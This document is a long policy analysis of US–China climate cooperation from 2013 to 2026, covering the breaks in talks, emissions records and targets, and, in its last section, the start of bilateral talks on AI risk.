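Little evidence suggests that progress on climate led to progress on the other issues. Blinken and Yellen reached Beijing before Kerry did, and the obstacles to the drug and military talks had nothing to do with emissions. China's environment ministry presented even the July climate talks as carrying out what the presidents had agreed in Bali, according to Xinhua's *China-U.S. climate dialogue held in Beijing* (2023). Li likewise saw the Sunnylands statement as part of the effort to stabilise relations before the summit.

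The Sunnylands statement was published a week after the talks ended, on the eve of the leaders' meeting, which also suggests that the meeting mattered. But COP28 was due to open on 30 November, which gave Kerry and Xie a separate deadline. The Glasgow declaration had also come during a UN conference and just before a summit, so neither case shows which deadline mattered more.

On balance, the talks needed the presidents' permission to restart, but only a small improvement in relations came with it. The balloon soon undid much of that improvement, yet Xie still invited Kerry. A substantial text took longer and came only when a second summit was near. This counts against the idea that climate can be a standalone issue, but also against the strongest Chinese version of linkage, in which climate cooperation can be no better than the rest of the relationship.

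### The working group without Kerry and Xie

In 2023 Woodroofe worried that the chance would be lost once the two old envoys, Kerry and Xie, were gone, asking, "If not them now, then who?" Both left their posts within months of the Sunnylands statement. John Podesta, who had helped negotiate the 2014 announcement, replaced Kerry, and Liu Zhenmin, a former vice foreign minister, replaced Xie. The channel stayed open after the change, so it did not depend entirely on one friendship.

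The new envoys led the working group's meeting in Washington on 8 and 9 May 2024. Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action* lists the topics they discussed, including methane, industrial nitrous oxide, food waste, textiles and recycling standards. It also includes China's intention to phase down coal use in 2026–2030, which the Sunnylands text had left out, and the American aim of fully clean electricity by 2035, though neither was a new commitment. The two sides planned to exchange more information on how to reach these goals, to train people in measuring and reducing methane, and to host a second summit on methane and similar gases at that year's UN conference in Baku, Azerbaijan.

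The two countries carried out several of these plans. American and Chinese officials met in Berkeley, California, at the end of May for an event on climate action by states, provinces and cities, by the deadline Kerry and Xie had set. Podesta went to Beijing in September for another round of talks with Liu, and the methane summit took place in Baku in November. The two countries issued no joint statement that year comparable to Sunnylands.

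The group also continued through two disputes. Less than a week after the May meeting, Biden sharply raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars and solar cells. In July China halted talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, but it did not suspend the climate group, and it received Podesta seven weeks later. Beijing had answered a security dispute by closing a security channel, as it had with the cyber group in 2014. Arms sales are a more routine dispute than Pelosi's visit was, so this does not show that the group would have survived another crisis as serious as that visit.

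Stern told NewsChina in November 2024, a few days after Trump's election, that there was "some progress, but not as much as we saw before" in the Kerry and Podesta years. He considered methane the most important part of the Sunnylands statement and said China had not moved enough on it.

Neither government had suspended the working group when Biden left office on 20 January 2025. Podesta's job ended the same day, which left the group without an American leader.

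## Did rivalry or US elections end climate cooperation?

Trump did not appoint a climate envoy to replace Podesta, and the working group with China stopped meeting. This happened because Americans had elected a president who did not want the talks, as they had in 2016, and not because of a new quarrel with Beijing.

Official climate cooperation between the two countries has broken off three times since 2013. China suspended it in August 2022 over Taiwan, and it resumed after a little over three months. The United States broke it off the other two times, when Trump took office in 2017 and 2025. The first of these breaks lasted four years, and the second had lasted nearly two by December 2026.

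### The break of 2017

The Climate Change Working Group faded in 2017, with no definite end date. That April, Trump and Xi agreed to replace the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, whose yearly meeting had given the group its deadline, with four dialogues on security, the economy, law enforcement and cultural ties. None covered climate. The group had clearly stopped by 2020, when Xie, Podesta and others meeting unofficially wanted their governments to revive it.

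Leaving the Paris Agreement took longer. Trump announced the exit in June 2017, but the agreement did not let a country give notice during its first three years as a member, so he had to wait until November 2019, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) explained. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost, and Biden brought the country back 107 days later. Climate talks with China had stopped about four years before Biden took office, while the US was still a member, so treaty membership is a poor guide to whether two governments are working together.

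Rivalry does not explain the timing of this break. The trade war began in 2018, more than a year after Trump took office. He made a friendly state visit to Beijing in November 2017, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump's Visit to China* (2017) opens with trade and North Korea.

However, China did feature in Trump's case against the Paris Agreement. When he announced the withdrawal, he complained that China could keep increasing its emissions for years while the agreement held the United States back. A president who sees a climate agreement as a gift to a rival is partly responding to the rivalry, so rivalry and elections are not completely separate causes. But hostility to China alone would not explain why Trump also cut American climate funding for poor countries, or why he left an agreement that included America's closest allies.

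### The break of 2025

Trump moved faster the second time, because the three-year bar had expired. The UN received his notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2025, a week after his inauguration, according to Gulf Times' *UN receives formal US withdrawal notification from Paris climate agreement*. His administration then sent no official delegation to COP30, that November's UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil. In *2025*, an article in the environmental magazine Grist, Sadasivam (2025) described the United States as being in "self-imposed isolation".

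Trump also went further than in his first term. On 7 January 2026 he announced that the United States would leave the UN climate convention itself, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, and the United Nations received the notice on 27 February. In December 2026 the United States was outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention, which it was due to leave in less than three months.

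Withdrawing from the convention makes the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement harder to undo. A country can rejoin the agreement 30 days after filing the papers, so Biden was able to return the US to it within a month of taking office. But only parties to the convention can belong to the agreement (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). After February 2027, a president who wanted to return would have to rejoin both treaties.

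Eighteen members of the House of Representatives went to COP31, the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, to press for renewed cooperation. One of them, the Democrat Yassamin Ansari, said her party's gains in that month's midterm elections were a chance to start preparing a return to the Paris Agreement. She acknowledged that the United States had damaged its partners' trust and expected the country to lead on climate again only if a Democratic administration took office in 2029. In *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, Nevitt (2026) expected people to judge the conference mainly by who filled the space the United States had left.

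These reversals in American policy also weaken climate talks while they are under way. American targets usually run for about ten years, but a presidential term lasts four. A Chinese negotiator who has seen two American administrations abandon their predecessors' promises has good reason to offer little in return for another promise.

The two kinds of break also need different remedies. In 2022 both envoys stayed in their posts, and one meeting between the presidents was enough to restart their work. After January 2025 the Chinese envoy had no American counterpart, and China had made no demand that it could drop to reopen the talks. Treating climate as a standalone issue, as Kerry had proposed, could not protect the talks from an American president who opposed climate cooperation with any country.

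### The thaw of 2026

In 2021, Wang Yi told Kerry that climate cooperation could not be separated from overall US–China relations. Those relations improved in 2026, which makes it possible to see whether climate cooperation did too.

In the spring of 2025, the United States and China had tariffs of more than 100% on each other's goods. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called this period the lowest point in relations for about half a century. A truce followed that autumn. In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, and he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Xi paid a state visit to Washington in September, and the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when China hosted that year's APEC summit.

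Relations improved in several areas. The two governments set up boards to manage trade and investment and agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods. Their police forces worked together on drug cases, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on communicating in a crisis.

The improvement was still shaky. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, told DigiChina that the May summit had done little to strengthen a "fragile détente". Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* argued that almost every force in the relationship was pulling the two countries apart, citing American sanctions on Chinese oil refineries shortly before the visit. In November, Ng's (2026) *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement on AI chips or export controls.

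### What the presidents put on the agenda

Climate does not appear in the published accounts of the May summit. Xi called for more cooperation in trade, health, agriculture, tourism, law enforcement and contacts between ordinary people, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The Belt and Road News Network reported that Wang Yi added diplomacy and military affairs when he briefed reporters. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covered aircraft, farm goods, rare earths, Iran and North Korea.

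In September, ChinaTechNews' *AI, trade, Taiwan and climate* (2026) predicted that any meaningful discussion of climate would be "notably absent" from the Washington talks. Climate had been on the agenda at Xi's previous state visit, in 2015. The Chinese record suggests the prediction was right. The account of the talks in Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) deals mainly with trade, AI and Taiwan. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists even minor results, such as the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta, but nothing on climate.

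China agreed in the September package to buy at least 10 million tonnes of US coal a year in both 2027 and 2028, according to the White House fact sheet summarised in ChinaTechNews' *US China trade deal* (2026). The White House presented the purchase as part of Trump's effort to revive the American coal industry. China left the coal purchase off its own list of eight results.

The coal will make little difference to emissions. China burns nearly 5 billion tonnes a year, so each year's purchase is about 0.2% of its use, and some of it will probably replace coal that China would have bought elsewhere. The deal is better evidence of what Trump wanted from China on energy. American officials were selling China coal in 2026, whereas their predecessors in 2013 had worked with Chinese officials on cleaner boilers and carbon capture.

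In September, Trump also urged Xi to produce more refined petroleum to steady energy markets. Two months later in Shenzhen, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin announced that their countries planned to "increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration also covers UN reform, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons, but not climate.

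Xi and Trump's meeting that day covered trade, drugs, illegal migration, online fraud, AI and Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. The plan could still include climate, but nothing in the Chinese account suggests it will.

In August 2022 China halted military contacts and cooperation on migration, crime, drugs and climate. By November 2026 official Chinese accounts reported progress in all of these fields except climate. The presidents had also agreed to talk about AI and, with Russia, about reducing nuclear risks, so they were still interested in some shared dangers.

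The timing was also favourable. The Shenzhen meeting took place the day before COP31 was due to end. In 2022 a meeting between the two presidents during a UN climate conference had restarted formal talks, and in 2023 a meeting two weeks before the next conference had coincided with the Sunnylands statement. China was also hosting APEC, as it had in 2014. That year, its wish for a big announcement helped Podesta and Stern finish their deal.

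### What the thaw tests

The improvement in US–China relations in 2026 was not enough to bring climate cooperation back. Climate talks had resumed in Bali in November 2022 after a much smaller improvement, even though Biden and Xi settled none of their main disputes there. The important difference is that Trump, unlike Biden, did not want climate talks.

This weakens the hope that climate cooperation would recover if the two governments first repaired the rest of their relationship, as Kevin Tu recommended in 2022. His advice assumes that both governments would want to cooperate on climate once they were on better terms. None of this refutes Wang Yi, who never said that good relations would guarantee climate cooperation.

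China's silence is harder to explain than Trump's. Chinese officials chose what to include in their accounts and could have reported that Xi raised climate even if Trump ignored him. Perhaps Xi saw no point in spoiling a good meeting with a subject his guest disliked. He may also have raised it privately, since official accounts are selective. But when Biden was president, Chinese officials had treated climate cooperation as something the US wanted from them, so once the US stopped asking, China had little to gain from offering it.

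### States, cities and former officials

Stern had expected climate talks between the two national governments to end. He told NewsChina a few days after the 2024 election that Trump was almost certain to leave the Paris Agreement again and would probably not bring up climate when he met Xi. But he thought cooperation would continue among states and cities and in Track II dialogues. Chinese academics and officials, some very senior, had told him over the previous year that they would want this if Trump won.

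Something similar had happened after the first break. Jerry Brown, then California's governor, met Xi in Beijing within a week of Trump's announcement in June 2017 and signed an agreement on clean technology with China's science ministry. The Track II meetings of 2020 may also have helped Kerry and Xie issue a joint statement less than three months after Biden took office, although the two already knew each other from the Obama years.

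The evidence for the second break is thinner. Stephen Orlins, who leads the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and Yang Bin, a dean at Tsinghua University, discussed climate and business at a conference in Shanghai on 20 October 2026. According to Beijing Review's *Beyond political cycles* (2026), Orlins said that American and Chinese experts still agreed on a lot about climate. He argued that most green technologies should not count as national security concerns and that Chinese electric-car technology could speed up the American transition. Yang urged people to look beyond short-term political cycles.

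This shows that prominent people could still meet in China and talk openly about climate, and that a state-run magazine would publicise it. But a public panel is a much weaker form of contact than the private meetings of 2020, where former negotiators worked on what their governments should do next. The session was also largely about what companies could do.

California's agreements were the most likely of these ties to last, because a change of president does not cancel an agreement a state signed itself. Governor Gavin Newsom renewed the state's partnership with China in 2023, but there is little public evidence of what the two sides did under it in 2025 and 2026. Stern's forecast is right about the national channel, partly supported on unofficial contacts, and unconfirmed on California.

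Even an active partnership with California could not replace cooperation between the national governments, because a governor cannot set a US emissions target or negotiate for the country at a UN conference. But states and former officials can exchange technical knowledge and stay in touch with their Chinese counterparts, which makes it easier to resume cooperation when a new president wants to.

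### Counting the months

One way to compare rivalry and US elections is to count how long each kept the official climate channel from working. The count below treats the channel as working whenever the two countries' climate envoys or their working group were free to hold formal talks. It runs from April 2013, when the governments set up the working group, to November 2026, with each period rounded to the nearest month. The first working group had no clear closing date, so the count uses Trump's first inauguration as its end.

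| State of the channel | Periods | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Working | April 2013–January 2017; January 2021–August 2022; November 2022–January 2025 | 45 + 19 + 26 = 90 |
| Not working after a US election | January 2017–January 2021; January 2025–November 2026 | 48 + 22 = 70 |
| Suspended by China over Taiwan | August–November 2022 | 3 |

The channel was out of action for 73 of the 163 months, and American elections account for 70 of those 73, or 96%.

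Changing the start date makes little difference. Starting the count at the 2014 announcement would remove 19 working months and no others. Dating the reopening from Kerry and Xie's joint statement of April 2021, instead of Biden's inauguration, would add three months to those attributed to the elections.

The end date of the count matters more. A count ending when Biden left office would include 48 months lost to an election and three lost to Taiwan. If the present break lasts until Trump's term ends in January 2029, elections will account for 96 lost months. Counting only Biden's four years would reverse the result, because Taiwan caused every lost month in that period. Much of the debate about keeping climate separate dates from those years, which may be why it was so much about China's behaviour and so little about American elections.

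The elections' share of the lost time also depends on what counts as a working channel. The suspension over Taiwan cancelled the first meeting of the working group promised in Glasgow, and the group did not meet until May 2024. If the channel was closed until then, the time lost over Taiwan rises from three months to 21, and the elections' share falls from 96% to 77%. This probably attributes too much of the delay to Taiwan, since Xie's illness and the balloon also contributed.

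The count also tends to understate the damage from rivalry, because China could suspend climate talks only when they were taking place. During Trump's first term, the two countries fought a trade war, blamed each other for the pandemic and clashed over Hong Kong, and the United States sold Taiwan large quantities of arms. If climate talks had been under way, China might have suspended them over any of these disputes. The figures show what stopped the talks between 2013 and 2026, but three breaks are too few to estimate how likely a future crisis over Taiwan would be to stop them again.

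## The case that competition does more than talks, and what emissions show

The official climate channel was closed for 73 months, but that matters only if the talks achieved something while it was open. Andrew Erickson, who teaches strategy at the US Naval War College, and Gabriel Collins, who studies energy policy at Rice University, were among those who doubted that they did. They made their case in *Competition with China Can Save the Planet* (Erickson and Collins, 2021), which Foreign Affairs published four days before Kerry and Xie issued their first joint statement.

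### Pressure instead of partnership

Erickson and Collins began their argument with coal. China was burning more than four billion tonnes a year, about half the world's total. In 2020 it added a net 30 gigawatts or so of coal-fired capacity, while the rest of the world lost 17. Nearly 200 gigawatts more were under construction, approved or awaiting permits. Coal plants often run for 40 years, so they thought these plants were better evidence of China's plans than Xi's promise of carbon neutrality by 2060.

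Collins and Erickson also thought that asking for cooperation was itself a mistake. Chinese leaders know that no climate effort can succeed without them, so governments that seek their help arrive as "supplicants" and make the first concessions. Beijing could then ask for silence on human rights or the South China Sea. As an early example, they cited a February 2021 call in which the European Union's climate chief, Frans Timmermans, reportedly avoided both human rights and the EU's planned carbon border tax. In return, they expected China to offer promises that it would break, be unable to keep, or keep only because its economy had slowed. *China's Climate Cooperation Smokescreen*, a longer version of their argument, called this "entrapment".

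Their alternative was a coalition of industrial countries that would tax goods according to the emissions released in making them. Chinese steel made with coal power would cost more abroad, giving Chinese leaders a commercial reason to clean up their factories. They wrote that "only the bottom line" would persuade China, in a passage quoted in Rice University's *Competition, not cooperation, will incentivize emissions reductions in China*. They left room for later talks, because they expected a united coalition to bring China to more productive ones.

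Colgan and Miller (2022), in *The rewards of rivalry*, were also hopeful about competition. They described the United States and China as leaders of "two rival hierarchies" and argued that the contest between them could speed up climate progress.

### Each country for its own reasons

In a simpler version of the argument, each government does what suits it at home, without pressure from anyone, and the joint texts record what it had already decided. Alex Wang's point about Chinese leaders in 2021 was similar, as was Xi's insistence in 2023 that China would set its own pace.

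China's energy policy fits this account well. Agora Energy China's *China’s energy transition and climate status report 2026* (2026) describes climate action as "increasingly an industrial growth strategy", because China sells the world electric cars, batteries and solar panels. Security is another motive, since imports met 72.7% of China's oil demand in 2025 and every electric car reduces that dependence. Making chemicals from coal instead of oil also reduces it but adds to emissions, and China's use of coal for chemicals grew by 15% that year. A government that acts for its own reasons will therefore cut emissions in some industries and raise them in others.

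American domestic politics has had even larger effects. In 2024 Rhodium Group, a research firm, projected that US greenhouse gas emissions would be 38–56% below their 2005 level by 2035. A year later it projected 26–35%. Gaffney and King (2026), in *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025*, attribute most of the change to Congress's cuts to clean-energy tax credits and the Trump administration's repeal of climate rules. US emissions in 2005 were about 6.5 billion tonnes, so the change adds roughly 0.8 to 1.4 billion tonnes to the forecast for 2035, which is more than any US–China text has promised to cut.

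### How the 2014 targets turned out

Gaffney and King put US emissions in 2025 at 18% below their 2005 level, well short of the 26–28% target that Obama had announced. Emissions rose by 2.4% that year, mainly because a cold winter increased heating and expensive natural gas led power companies to burn more coal. Trump's new policies had hardly begun to affect emissions.

To reach Obama's 2025 target, US emissions needed to fall by 2.3–2.8% a year after 2020. Rhodium estimates that they were about 6% higher in 2025 than in 2020, when the pandemic had pushed them down. Measured from 2019, they had fallen by about 1% a year. In *Taking Stock 2026*, Kolus, King and colleagues (2026) expect emissions in 2030 to be 26–29% below their 2005 level. That would meet Obama's target five years late and deliver only about half the cut Biden promised for 2030.

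The missed American target counts against the view that joint texts only record existing plans, because the target went beyond what the country was on course to do. But announcing it alongside Xi did not make the United States meet it.

China has mostly done more than it promised in 2014. It raised its targets in the NDC it filed in October 2021, which Carbon Brief reviewed in *What does China’s new Paris Agreement pledge mean for climate*.

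| | 2014 announcement | 2021 NDC | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions peak | Around 2030 | Before 2030 | Broadly flat since March 2024 |
| Non-fossil share of energy | Around 20% by 2030 | Around 25% by 2030 | 21.7% in 2025 |
| Wind and solar capacity | None | More than 1,200 GW by 2030 | About 1,840 GW at the end of 2025 |
| CO2 per unit of GDP | None | More than 65% below 2005 by 2030 | Disputed |

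China's non-fossil share was 19.8% in 2024, according to UNEP's *China’s 2035 nationally determined contribution report*. The country therefore reached the 20% goal, which Podesta and Stern had pressed it to publish, about five years early. To reach 25%, it must now gain 3.3 percentage points in five years. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* reported capacity of 1,200 gigawatts of solar power and 640 of wind.

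The evidence on carbon dioxide is good but not conclusive. Lauri Myllyvirta, the analyst who had called a stand-alone climate track a "pipe dream", estimates that China's emissions rose by 2% in the first quarter of 2026 and fell by 1% in the second (Myllyvirta, *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*, 2026). He estimates that they fell by 3.1% in the third quarter, which left them 0.5% lower for the year so far (Myllyvirta, *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*, 2026). The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, projects that emissions for the whole of 2026 will fall by 0.9% in China and 1.3% in the United States (reported in Carbon Brief, *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026*, 2026).

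Emissions have plateaued and recently dipped, but it is too early to call this a peak. Part of the dip came from the war with Iran, which disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. China's oil use fell by about 9% in the second quarter. Some of that drop may last, because drivers responded by switching to electric vehicles, which made up a record 67% of passenger car sales in September.

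China's carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of GDP, is harder to judge. The government reported a fall of 17.7% between 2020 and 2025, but its yearly figures add up to only 12.4%. Agora Energy China calculated 14.3%. The government changed how it defines carbon intensity during the period and has not published a full explanation of the difference. All three figures are below the government's 18% target for those years.

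### What Erickson and Collins got right

They were right to distrust China's promises on coal. China promised in Glasgow that its coal use would fall. This was the only promise in the joint texts that would have cut its coal use, but the texts did not hold China to it. China's new five-year plans, published in 2026, require only that coal use level off by 2030. China also had 204 gigawatts of coal plants under construction that year.

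But the plants did not have the effect that Erickson and Collins expected. Coal-fired generation fell by 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026 even as China kept building plants, because the average plant now runs for fewer hours. In 2021 they called serious decarbonisation in China "a distant prospect", and emissions stopped growing about three years later. Their prediction that China might keep its promises by default was partly right, since a long slump in the construction industry has reduced emissions from cement and steel.

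Nobody knows whether their remedy would have worked, because the coalition never formed. The European Union's carbon charge on imports took effect only in January 2026, nearly two years after China's emissions levelled off. Chinese companies may have acted early because they knew the charge was coming, but Myllyvirta attributes the plateau mainly to clean power, electric vehicles and falling construction. Washington put its heaviest pressure on the wrong goods for cutting emissions, raising tariffs on Chinese electric cars and solar cells, which reduce emissions when people use them, instead of taxing steel according to the coal burned to make it.

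Competition did matter, but in a different way than they proposed. Chinese companies competed to sell clean equipment, first in China and then abroad, which made it cheap enough to replace fossil fuels. They did this for profit and with their government's support, not because of American pressure.

The record on leverage is mixed. Beijing tried to use the talks to win concessions, as its two lists of demands in 2021 and its suspension of the talks in 2022 showed. There is no public evidence that Washington made any. Biden's sanctions on solar companies and the restrictions on Huawei stayed in place.

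### The 2035 target

China filed its newest NDC on 3 November 2025, nine months after the talks with Washington had ended. It confirmed the 7–10% cut from peak emissions that Xi had announced that September and promised to "strive to do better", according to IGSD's *A First Look at China’s 2035 NDC* (2025). The cut was China's first absolute emissions reduction target, but experts quoted in Carbon Brief's *What does China’s new Paris Agreement pledge mean for climate action* judged it "far short" of what the Paris Agreement's temperature goals require. The NDC also set goals of a 30% non-fossil share and 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar power.

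The size of the cut depends on a peak that China has not defined. *Beyond the headline targets* (2026), from CREA, the research centre where Myllyvirta works, points out that the five-year plans give no peak year, peak level or cap on total emissions. Their main binding target is a 17% cut in carbon intensity between 2025 and 2030, which Xinhua's *China targets 17-pct cut in carbon intensity by 2030* (2026) also reported.

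A country can meet an intensity target while its emissions rise. If China's economy grows by 5% a year, as it did in 2025, it will be about 28% larger in 2030. Cutting emissions per unit of GDP by 17% would then leave total emissions at 1.28 × 0.83, or about 1.06 times their 2025 level. If every greenhouse gas followed that path and peaked there, a 7–10% cut from that peak would leave emissions in 2035 only about 1.5–5% below those of 2025. Emissions would have to start falling before 2030 for the same percentage cut to bring them much further below their 2025 level.

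The renewable goal is also easy to meet. To reach 3,600 gigawatts, China must add about 176 gigawatts of wind and solar power a year from 2026 to 2035, and it added about 430 in 2025.

The target covers all greenhouse gases, as China had agreed at Sunnylands, but the plan for gases other than carbon dioxide is small. China aims to carry out projects by 2030 that would cut these gases by the equivalent of 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which CREA estimates is about 1% of the country's emissions of them. The reductions are relative to what each project would otherwise have emitted, so total emissions of these gases could still rise.

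### Emissions with the channel open and shut

If the talks were holding down China's emissions from month to month, emissions should have grown faster after the talks stopped. The annual figures show no sign of this.

| Year | Channel | China's CO2 emissions | Wind and solar building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Open | Up 0.8% | More solar than in 2023, when China added over 200 GW |
| 2025 | Shut from 20 January | Down 0.3% | Record, about 430 GW |
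| 2026, to September | Shut | Down 0.5% | Slower solar; strong growth in wind |

The 2024 figure comes from Reuters' *China's CO2 Emissions Haven't Risen For 18 Months, Analysis Finds*, and the 2025 figure from *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months* (Myllyvirta, 2026). Most of the growth in 2024 came at the start of the year, and emissions then fell in the second quarter and stayed at or just below the previous year's level in the third, according to *No growth for China's emissions in Q3 2024 despite coal-power rebound* (Myllyvirta, 2024). The plateau therefore began while the channel was open and continued after it closed.

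Comparing emissions in the months before and after the talks ended does not show that the talks had no effect, or that ending them helped. Energy projects take time, so many of the solar farms that opened in 2025 were planned while Podesta and Liu were still meeting. An agreement that changed a target or a law would also keep affecting emissions after the talks ended, and the comparison would miss that effect.

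Emissions are a poor test of whether the talks helped, because too much else changed at the same time. The pandemic, the property slump, the weather and the oil crisis all affected China's emissions and were unrelated to the talks. US emissions were just as erratic, rising by 6.3% in 2021 and falling by 3.5% in 2023, though the channel was open in both years. The channel worked when Americans had elected a president who cared about climate. Such presidents also pass climate policies at home, so better American results in those years would not show that talking to China had helped.

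The data are also too uncertain to reveal a modest effect. Agora Energy China reports that China's emissions rose by 0.5% in 2025, while Myllyvirta estimates that they fell by 0.3%. The gap is 0.8% of China's emissions, or about 85 million tonnes a year. That is almost three times China's 2030 goal for other greenhouse gases. If the talks had cut emissions by that much in 2024, the cut could not be detected in the annual totals.

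### What the talks may have added

The case for the talks therefore has to rest on particular results.

One effect of the talks was to give other governments confidence before the Paris conference. The United States and China had clashed in Copenhagen, and other governments had reason to expect the same in Paris. After the 2014 announcement, these governments knew that both countries would bring targets. Li Shuo of Greenpeace argued in 2022 that the two countries' exchanges had helped make the Paris Agreement possible.

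Governments would probably have reached some agreement in Paris anyway. They had already decided that each country would choose its own target, which removed much of what they had fought over in Copenhagen. Without the announcement, some countries might have waited longer or offered less, and the old quarrel over the duties of developed and developing countries would have been harder to settle. The talks made failure less likely, but nobody can measure how valuable that was because the conference succeeded.

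The 2013 HFC deal is better evidence that talks made a difference. Small island states, and then the United States, Canada and Mexico, had been proposing a phase-down since 2009, and China was among the large developing countries that resisted. China changed its position after direct negotiations with the United States, and the Kigali Amendment followed three years later.

An amendment would probably have come eventually without the deal, because many other countries wanted one and companies were developing substitutes. But it would probably have come later, since China made much of the world's HFC supply and could have held out with India. If the deal deserves credit for only a tenth of the half a degree of warming that Kerry hoped the amendment would avoid, its share is 0.05°C, which is a lot for a few weeks of negotiation. The result also depends on countries carrying out the amendment,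 and Kolus and colleagues note that a US rule of May 2026 delays American HFC standards by two to six years.

China's methane plan is the clearest case of a promise made to the United States and kept. China agreed in Glasgow in November 2021 to write the plan and published it in November 2023, as Kerry and Xie were finishing the Sunnylands text. The published plan covered coal mines, unlike the outline announced in Egypt, and set a goal for capturing and using the gas they release. However, it set no limit on China's total methane emissions.

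The timing suggests that the talks sped up the methane plan and may have helped to widen it, but China would probably have written one without them. Its five-year plan of March 2021, released eight months before Glasgow, called for stronger control of methane, and mines have good reasons to capture methane, which is explosive and can be sold as fuel. The 1% goal for 2030 supports Stern's complaint that China had not moved enough on methane.

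These cases suggest that the talks had little direct effect on what China or the United States emitted, probably too little to show up in the yearly figures. Their largest effect came through treaties with many other members, where an agreement between the two biggest emitters changed what the other members could achieve. This clearly happened once, with HFCs, and perhaps again in Paris.

### What was at stake in January 2025

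When the channel closed in 2025, the two governments lost the chance of another agreement like the one on HFCs, but China's solar factories and electric cars were not at risk, nor were most of the emissions cuts that came from them. Chances for such agreements are rare, so the governments were unlikely to miss one during a three-month suspension but could easily miss one during a four-year break. Methane was the obvious candidate for the next agreement, since the two countries had just held their second summit on it and neither had a strong target.

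The two countries also lost a place to ask each other about emissions data while the data they published were getting worse. Measuring emissions had been on the agenda of both working groups. The United States released its greenhouse gas inventory for 2023 only after a freedom of information request, and Gaffney and King doubt that the Trump administration will publish another. China changed its measure of carbon intensity without fully explaining the result.

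An American envoy would probably not have persuaded China to double its 2035 target. In 2014 the Americans failed to change the date by which China's emissions would peak, but they got China to publish an internal goal. A similar success in 2025 would have been getting China to state the level at which its emissions would peak. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how many tonnes China has promised to cut.

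## Have the AI talks been kept apart from the rest of the relationship?

Before the climate channel closed, the two governments had begun to talk about a second shared danger, advanced AI. At their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that officials should meet to discuss its risks. They also restored the military and drug channels, so the AI talks began as part of a general repair of relations. The two countries were still at odds over AI itself, as the United States had tightened its export controls on advanced chips about four weeks earlier.

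### One meeting in Geneva

Officials took six months to arrange a meeting. They met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed only AI. Two technology specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Yang handled relations with the United States in general, so the AI talks had no dedicated Chinese negotiator like Xie Zhenhua, who had worked on climate for years.

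In later accounts, Americans complained that China had sent diplomats instead of technical experts and had tied safety talks to chip controls. The first complaint is only partly fair. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, officials from the internet regulator and the science, industry and planning ministries also attended, though they may not have known how to test an AI model.

The official accounts partly support the second complaint. The Chinese ministry said its side had objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The White House said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. American officials had already told reporters that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. The two sides issued no joint text and set no date for another meeting.

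China would have been practising issue linkage if it had refused to discuss safety until Washington relaxed its chip controls. Complaining about the controls does not amount to such a refusal. Neither government described one, though it may have happened during the talks.

On the day of the Geneva meeting, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, solar cells and semiconductors, but neither delegation walked out. In August, when Biden's national security adviser visited Beijing, China spoke of holding a second round of AI talks at a suitable time, along with a call between the two militaries' theater commanders. The commanders held their call in September, but the second round of AI talks had not taken place when Biden left office.

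China had suspended the climate talks on a known date and for a stated reason. The AI talks lapsed without either, which makes their failure harder to explain. An outside observer could not tell whether the cause was the chip dispute, the approaching American election or a lack of interest.

### A sentence about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made more progress in person. In Lima on 16 November 2024, at the APEC summit, they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. The presidents also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

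Four months earlier, China had halted talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The presidents reached their agreement on AI and nuclear weapons while those talks were still suspended, which makes it the best example from Biden's term of AI being kept apart from a dispute over Taiwan.

The promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control also required little of either government. The United States had already made this its policy in 2022, and there was no public sign that China planned to let a computer launch its missiles. The presidents set up no body to work out what "control" would mean in practice, and neither side could check the other's systems. As with the 2014 targets, neither government had much reason to demand something in return for such a small commitment.

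### The gap, and the agreement in Beijing

Trump's return in January 2025 ended official work on climate, and no AI talks took place in his first year either. But he was not firmly opposed to discussing AI with China. After the trade truce of autumn 2025 calmed relations, he and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

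The order of events fits what Wang Yi told Kerry in 2021. Relations improved first, beginning with trade, and AI followed. Neither government had kept a small AI channel open during the 2025 tariff war, when the two countries might have needed one.

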